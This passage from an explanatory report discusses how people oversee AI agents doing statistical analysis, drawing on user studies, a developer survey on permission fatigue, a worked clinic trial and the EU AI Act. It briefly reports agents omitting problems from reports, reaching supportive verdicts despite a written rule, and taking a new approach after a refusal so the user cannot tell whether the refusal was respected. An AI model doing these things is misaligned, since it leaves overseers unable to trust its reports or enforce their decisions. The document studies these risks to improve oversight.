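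### Did any of these studies test experts?

None of these studies tested statistical experts as a group. Flowco's participants were students, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately recruited novices. Sabouri and colleagues do not report separate results for their four finance professionals. Chen and colleagues classified six of their 15 participants as experts, defined as having more than five years of training in computer science or experience of building agents. They classified the one participant whose field was statistics as a novice.

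These participants' attitudes may therefore differ from those of experts with an established way of working. For example, half of the people in the PISTA study said they would defer to an AI's statistical recommendation over their own hunch, but a statistician who disliked watching REX might answer differently.

### HiLSVA and the choice of more automation

The *HiLSVA* study (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) included experts in fields other than statistics, and most of them chose full automation when they had the option. HiLSVA is an agent-based system for scientific visualization, which turns data such as a body scan or a simulated storm into images. The 12 participants were three visualization experts, four scientists who knew this kind of data and five novices.

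Each participant completed three tasks, each in a different mode. In the fully automatic mode, the system worked with minimal intervention. In the half-automatic mode, participants could guide it. In the mixed-initiative mode, the system also drew on earlier feedback and asked for help when it was uncertain. Participants then chose the mode for a fourth task. Seven chose the fully automatic mode, two the half-automatic mode and three the mixed-initiative mode. Five of the seven experts and scientists chose full automation, compared with two of the five novices.

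The groups were too small for the difference between them to mean much, but the result still counts against the idea that expertise always makes people want to approve each step. Ai and colleagues suggest that participants valued speed on a task they thought the system could handle. The automatic mode averaged 9.8 minutes per task, compared with 11.7 for the half-automatic mode and 13.5 for the mixed-initiative mode, although these differences were not statistically significant. Participants had also seen little go wrong, answering an average of 11.75 out of 12 questions about the images correctly.

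Only part of this result is likely to carry over to statistical inference. In Ai and colleagues' worked example of the fourth task, the user specifies which variables to display and what kind of image to make, and the system produces the animations. The equivalent in the clinic's trial would be asking for Welch's test on two named columns, a kind of help experts already accept. In Ai and colleagues' one example of a scientific analysis, the system helps to find vortices in a flow, but they left this example out of the user study because novices might not have understood the methods. So no participant let the system decide how to draw a conclusion from data.

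Mistakes are also easier to see in an image. In another of Ai and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the bones of a foot, notices that the toe bones are only partly visible, and adjusts the picture by hand. A p-value of 0.045 from Student's t-test, however, looks as reasonable as 0.23 from Welch's. Images can also mislead, such as when poor settings hide a structure, but they usually give the viewer more signs of a mistake than a p-value does. The participants also had less at stake than most analysts, because they received a fixed $30 and did not have to defend the result to anyone. They had also already spent about half an hour on the earlier tasks.

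The wish to have control available without always using it probably does carry over to statistics. In a questionnaire after the last task, all 12 participants gave the ability to return to earlier steps the maximum score of 5, and the ability to adjust the system's autonomy averaged 4.8, even though most of them had just chosen full automation. One of the analysts in the Wizard-of-Oz study had asked for something similar, a switch between a lazy mode and a control mode. A statistician might likewise hand over a routine analysis after watching an agent do it well many times. But past success is a weaker guide in statistics than in drawing images. An agent that has run Welch's test correctly on twenty trials will still get the twenty-first wrong if a nurse measured some patients twice and nobody told the agent.

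## What human oversight of an AI analysis has to cover

Analysts can keep control of an analysis without giving every choice equal attention. The choice of sample or comparison can reverse the conclusion, but many other choices, such as how to label a graph, cannot change it. Someone overseeing an AI agent could approve every step, only the final report, or only the few choices that could change the conclusion.

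### Three oversight arrangements

| The person approves | What they must know | What can slip through | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Enough statistics and programming to judge each step as it comes up, and how the data came about | A harmful choice among many harmless ones, or one that the agent never presents as a step | High, and it grows with the length of the analysis |
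| Only the final report | Enough to reconstruct the analysis from the code and estimates | Dropped analyses, problems the agent left out, and early mistakes that affected everything after them | Low for a quick read, very high for a real check |
| Choices that could change the verdict | What question the result must answer, what size of effect matters, and how the data came about | An alternative that nobody proposed, or an error that all the alternatives share | Moderate: some planning at the start and a few careful decisions later |

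*Towards automated data analysis* (Rodis, 2026) describes an analysis in which Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro looked for signs of electricity theft among 1.2 million Greek customer accounts. The model suggested ways to group similar accounts, wrote the code and interpreted the results, and a human supervisor checked the analysis at each of four stages. The supervisor noticed that the code did not use the graphics processor, that one script needed too much memory, and that the first report had no ratings for individual accounts. All of these faults are easy to notice because they show up as a slow program, a crash or a missing column.

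In the last stage, the model also proposed that each of four grouping methods should count as one vote against an account if the account fell into that method's riskiest 20% of groups. A different cutoff would change which households look suspicious, but the program would run just as smoothly. Rodis offers the work as a proof of concept, so it does not measure how many errors this kind of supervision catches.

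*Statistical Leadership of What?* (Gorst-Rasmussen, 2026) explains why a proper check of an AI analysis takes longer than reading the final report. Suppose the report includes a warning to interpret a subgroup result with care. The warning might be right because nobody planned the subgroups in advance, there were eleven of them, and the test had little power. To stand behind the warning, a statistician has to rerun enough of the analysis to establish those facts, which uses up the time AI was supposed to save.

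A report can also leave out problems the agent ran into. In the clinic's trial, for example, a file with a dozen patients' six-month readings might be missing. If the agent analysed the remaining patients without mentioning the file, readers couldn't tell from the report that data was missing.

A person can avoid much of this work by approving only the choices that could change the conclusion. They can skip the code for the graphs and concentrate on whether to adjust for starting blood pressure. But somebody first has to find out which choices matter, and an agent's list of alternatives may be incomplete.

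### Familiarity and time pressure

Approving every step is useful only if people read what they approve. The best recent evidence comes from software development, where agents such as Claude Code and Codex ask permission before running commands or changing files. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

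About 48% of the 107 people believed they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Over time, 34% had become less careful, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. People also relaxed when an agent performed well, and 32% watched it less closely after it had done well several times.

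Deadlines make people less careful too. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing whether the code worked and shipping it without reading any of it. In the survey, 42% of respondents sometimes read less of the agent's displayed reasoning, or skipped it, because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests among Claude Code users. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. The survey is also limited because it relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and nobody counted the mistakes they let through. It did not include questions about statistical decisions.

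Statistical decisions may be even easier to approve without scrutiny. About 77% of respondents looked harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% looked harder at unexpected requests. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and a statistical test only reads the data. A request to run Student's test on the clinic's unequal groups would therefore give developers none of the usual reasons to look harder, although it could reverse the conclusion.

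Asking people for approval less often helps only if they make real decisions when they are asked. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Writing rules in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. One likely reason is that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and people then explicitly approved most of the overreach when it came up. An analysis plan that tells the agent to "treat outliers appropriately" also postpones the decision.

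Some evidence supports checks in the middle of a task. In another experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the end result, since one early error can force a complete restart. This preference doesn't show that their final results were more accurate.

### A procedure for the clinic's trial

In the following procedure, people focus most of their effort on the start of the analysis, the choices that could change the verdict, and the conclusion. The example is the trial with 50 patients in each group.

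1. **Fix the question, the quantity to estimate and the decision rule before anyone sees results.** The clinic wants the average difference in systolic pressure at six months between patients offered the programme and patients not offered it. The analyst decides to use a single reading and adjust for starting pressure. The verdict will be "supported" only if the whole 95% interval is above zero. If it is not, the conclusion must also state whether a drop of 2 points, the smallest that would justify the cost, is still possible. The analyst also asks the nurse whether any patient appears in the table twice.
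2. **Let the agent propose and run alternatives.** It suggests leaving out the starting pressure, comparing changes since the start, averaging three readings, and adjusting for age. The analyst removes any option that would answer a different question, again before seeing results.
3. **Log every analysis, including those dropped.** The software that runs the code should write the log, because the agent's own account may have gaps. About 63% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents doubted what agents claimed to be doing, though the survey did not check whether those claims were false. The log should also count the patients in each analysis, so that a total of 88 instead of 100 reveals a missing file.
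4. **Test which choices flip the verdict.** The agent changes the planned analysis one choice at a time and reports each result alongside the original.
5. **Have a named person write or sign the conclusion.** That person needs the log and the estimates, and must be able to explain the choices that matter.

An analyst who refuses an option in the second step should specify what the refusal covers. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Similarly, if an analyst forbids an agent to delete extreme readings, the agent might switch to a method that gives them almost no weight. The instruction should therefore state whether it rules out only deletion or any method that reduces the influence of those readings.

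For the fourth step, suppose patients' starting and six-month pressures have a correlation of 0.5 and vary by the same amount. The exercise group started 2.2 points lower, so adjusting for starting pressure reduces the estimated drop from 5.0 to 5.0 − 0.5 × 2.2 = 3.9. It also reduces the standard error from 2.4 to about 2.4 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 2.1. These numbers are invented, like those in the clinic's earlier table.

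| Analysis | Estimated drop | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 3.9 | −0.2 to 8.0 | Not supported |
| Starting pressure left out | 5.0 | 0.2 to 9.8 | Supported |
| Change since the start | 2.8 | −2.0 to 7.6 | Not supported |
| Average of three readings | 4.3 | 0.2 to 8.4 | Supported |
| Also adjusted for age | 3.6 | −0.5 to 7.7 | Not supported |

Two choices reverse the conclusion, so the analyst examines those. Leaving out the starting blood pressure is hard to justify, because it credits the programme with part of a difference that existed before the programme began. Averaging three readings is easier to justify, since an average is usually more precise than a single reading. The analyst had not planned to average the readings and may well regret that.

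The planned verdict should still stand. If the analyst could switch to the average after seeing that it gives "supported", the rule would no longer limit false positives. The signed conclusion could be: "The trial did not meet its criterion for support. The best estimate is a drop of about 4 points, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of 8. Averaging three readings would have met the criterion." A rigid plan can hold the clinic to a poor choice, but the clinic can address this by thinking harder about the readings before the trial or by planning another trial.

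Changing one choice at a time can also mislead. Averaging the readings and adjusting for age together gives a drop of 4.0 and an interval from −0.1 to 8.1, so the verdict changes back. Three comparisons, two kinds of reading and two ways of handling age make twelve combinations, of which four give "supported". An agent can run all twelve in seconds, and the analyst then has to review only the choices that make the results differ.

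No combination would expose an error that they all share. If some patients appeared twice under different numbers, all twelve intervals would be wrong, which is why the question to the nurse belongs in the first step. Zhu regards requesting documentation or narrowing the claim as legitimate parts of an analysis, so if nobody knows the answer, the clinic might have to report only a description of the readings.

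Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately, but nobody has compared the whole procedure with the other two arrangements. The claim that each step makes the verdict more accurate is mostly an inference.

| Step | What studies have tested | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rule first | POPPER's fixed rule kept false positives at about its limit on test data, but Claude Code often reached supportive verdicts despite a written rule | An analyst's rule makes an agent's verdicts more accurate |
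| Run alternatives | Agents can run hundreds cheaply, though they sometimes omit important ones | An expert will notice what is missing |
| Log everything | 58% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs | People with a log catch more statistical errors |
| Look for flips | Gao and Xiao found single choices that overturned published claims | Attention to these choices works better than approval of every step |
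| Name a person | No study covered here tested this for AI analyses | A signature improves the verdict as well as settling who must explain it |

### The statistical analysis plan in clinical trials

Drug trials already include much of this procedure. A statistical analysis plan sets out in detail how statisticians will analyse a trial. According to Gorst-Rasmussen, they sign it before unblinding, when they learn who received which treatment. The company later submits its datasets and programs to the regulator along with the results. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics, also requires a named trial statistician. A 2019 addition covers the choice of the quantity to estimate.

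Statisticians usually explain such planning as a way to control false positives. Gorst-Rasmussen points out that a signed plan also lets a regulator verify when the company made each decision. The regulator needs this because it has never met the company's statistician, cannot repeat the trial, and assumes that the company has an interest in the result. The plan cannot show that a decision was right, so somebody also has to be available to defend it.

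The timing is harder to guarantee with an AI agent. A trial statistician cannot see the result early if someone else holds the list of treatments, but an agent with the complete table can calculate it while supposedly still planning. The clinic could imitate blinding by shuffling the column that shows each patient's group. The agent could then write and test all its code, and look for missing values, without learning whether the programme worked. Once the analyst had signed the plan, the clinic would supply the real column. This precaution extends trial practice, and the procedure above is much weaker without it.

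A full plan doesn't suit every analysis. For exploratory work, which looks for something worth studying further, Gorst-Rasmussen asks analysts instead to disclose how many ways they divided the data, which thresholds they considered, and what other conclusions are plausible. A log can provide most of that information. Exploratory work deserves more oversight than it usually gets, because a result from a mid-stage trial can later become the basis for the dose used throughout a development programme, and the important choices are already fixed by the time of the final trial's main analysis.

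### Who answers for the conclusion

The last step of the procedure requires a person, even if the agent could write a better conclusion. Gorst-Rasmussen, a statistician at the drug company Novo Nordisk, gives the most developed reason. He argues that a model can supply an account of what the data support, and of the choices behind it, but cannot owe that account to someone entitled to demand it and reject it. He calls owing such an account answerability.

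A statistician who signs a plan may have to defend it to a regulator and will lose credibility if the defence fails. Gorst-Rasmussen cites research suggesting that expecting to defend a choice changes how people make it. A model will not have to defend the plan later and loses nothing when people remember its mistakes. Its objections are also easier to avoid. Instead of overruling an objection, as with a statistician, a manager can ask the model again and may get a different answer.

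A human signature does not solve the problem if the signer only glances at the report. Gorst-Rasmussen borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher M. C. Elish to describe a person who is blamed for decisions they had no real capacity to change. Someone is in that position if they receive a finished analysis an hour before a deadline or approve hundreds of steps without time to read them.

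The best argument against reviewing every analysis is that a sufficiently reliable model can be treated like any other instrument. A clinic relies on its blood-pressure monitor because tests showed it to be accurate, not because someone can explain each reading. If an agent's analyses were correct 99% of the time, people who second-guessed each one might add more errors than they removed, as forecasters often do when they adjust a good model's predictions.

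Gorst-Rasmussen accepts much of this. The statistician's job would then shift from checking answers to establishing when the model is reliable enough to use. But somebody still has to judge whether a new study resembles the ones used to test the model, because nobody can tell from the score whether the clinic's trial has repeated readings.

The reply is therefore an argument against requiring a person to review every analysis. Whoever tested the system and whoever decided to use it on this trial would still be answerable. Gorst-Rasmussen himself thinks statisticians should build their judgment into software wherever they can make it mechanical, and should take responsibility for doing so.

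In Gorst-Rasmussen's hardest case, a company's AI agents analyse a trial, a regulator's agents review it and approve the drug, and nobody makes a mistake. If someone later asks why the trial excluded certain patients, the agents can answer at once, but no person is responsible for explaining that particular approval. Gorst-Rasmussen objects that an approval has authority because people with something at stake could have challenged it. This may not convince someone who only wants to know whether the drug works, and he leaves open whether such an approval could deserve trust. His argument is about who has the right to decide and who must explain the decision. He gives no evidence that people who must answer for their analyses are more accurate, and he belongs to the profession he is defending.

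### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into law, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

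- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. It does not require a person to approve every step. A system that returned only the word "supported" would be difficult to interpret correctly, so the article gives developers of high-risk systems a reason to supply the estimates as well. Its requirement that overseers be made aware of automation bias may achieve less, because a third of the respondents in the permission study knew that they had become less careful, and evidently knowing this had not made them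 careful again.

Whether the article applies to a data analysis system depends on the system's purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent", but that agents meet its definition of an AI system. The legal duties that apply to them depend on their field, their actions and the people they affect.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second covers listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Unless it profiles individual people, a system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural or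 preparatory task.

Examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page show where the line runs for data analysis:

| High-risk | Outside the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan | Dividing customers into groups to understand how they use a service |
| Flagging benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a case handler then takes over | Assessing claims from companies for reimbursement of costs |
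| Assessing an applicant's risk for life insurance | Analysing large datasets to design life insurance products |

The clinic's analysis probably isn't one of the listed uses, because it estimates an average effect and doesn't evaluate individual patients. The list probably would cover a public authority's system that decided which applicants qualified for the exercise programme as a healthcare benefit. Whether Article 14 applies therefore has little to do with how easily an analysis can go wrong. A flawed estimate of the average effect could influence the treatment of thousands of people without being subject to Article 14.

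Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Human oversight is a resulting duty, so adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A developer could not avoid the rules by having one agent clean benefit records, another do the scoring and a third write the report.

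None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes unexpected difficulty in complying to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems in the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.
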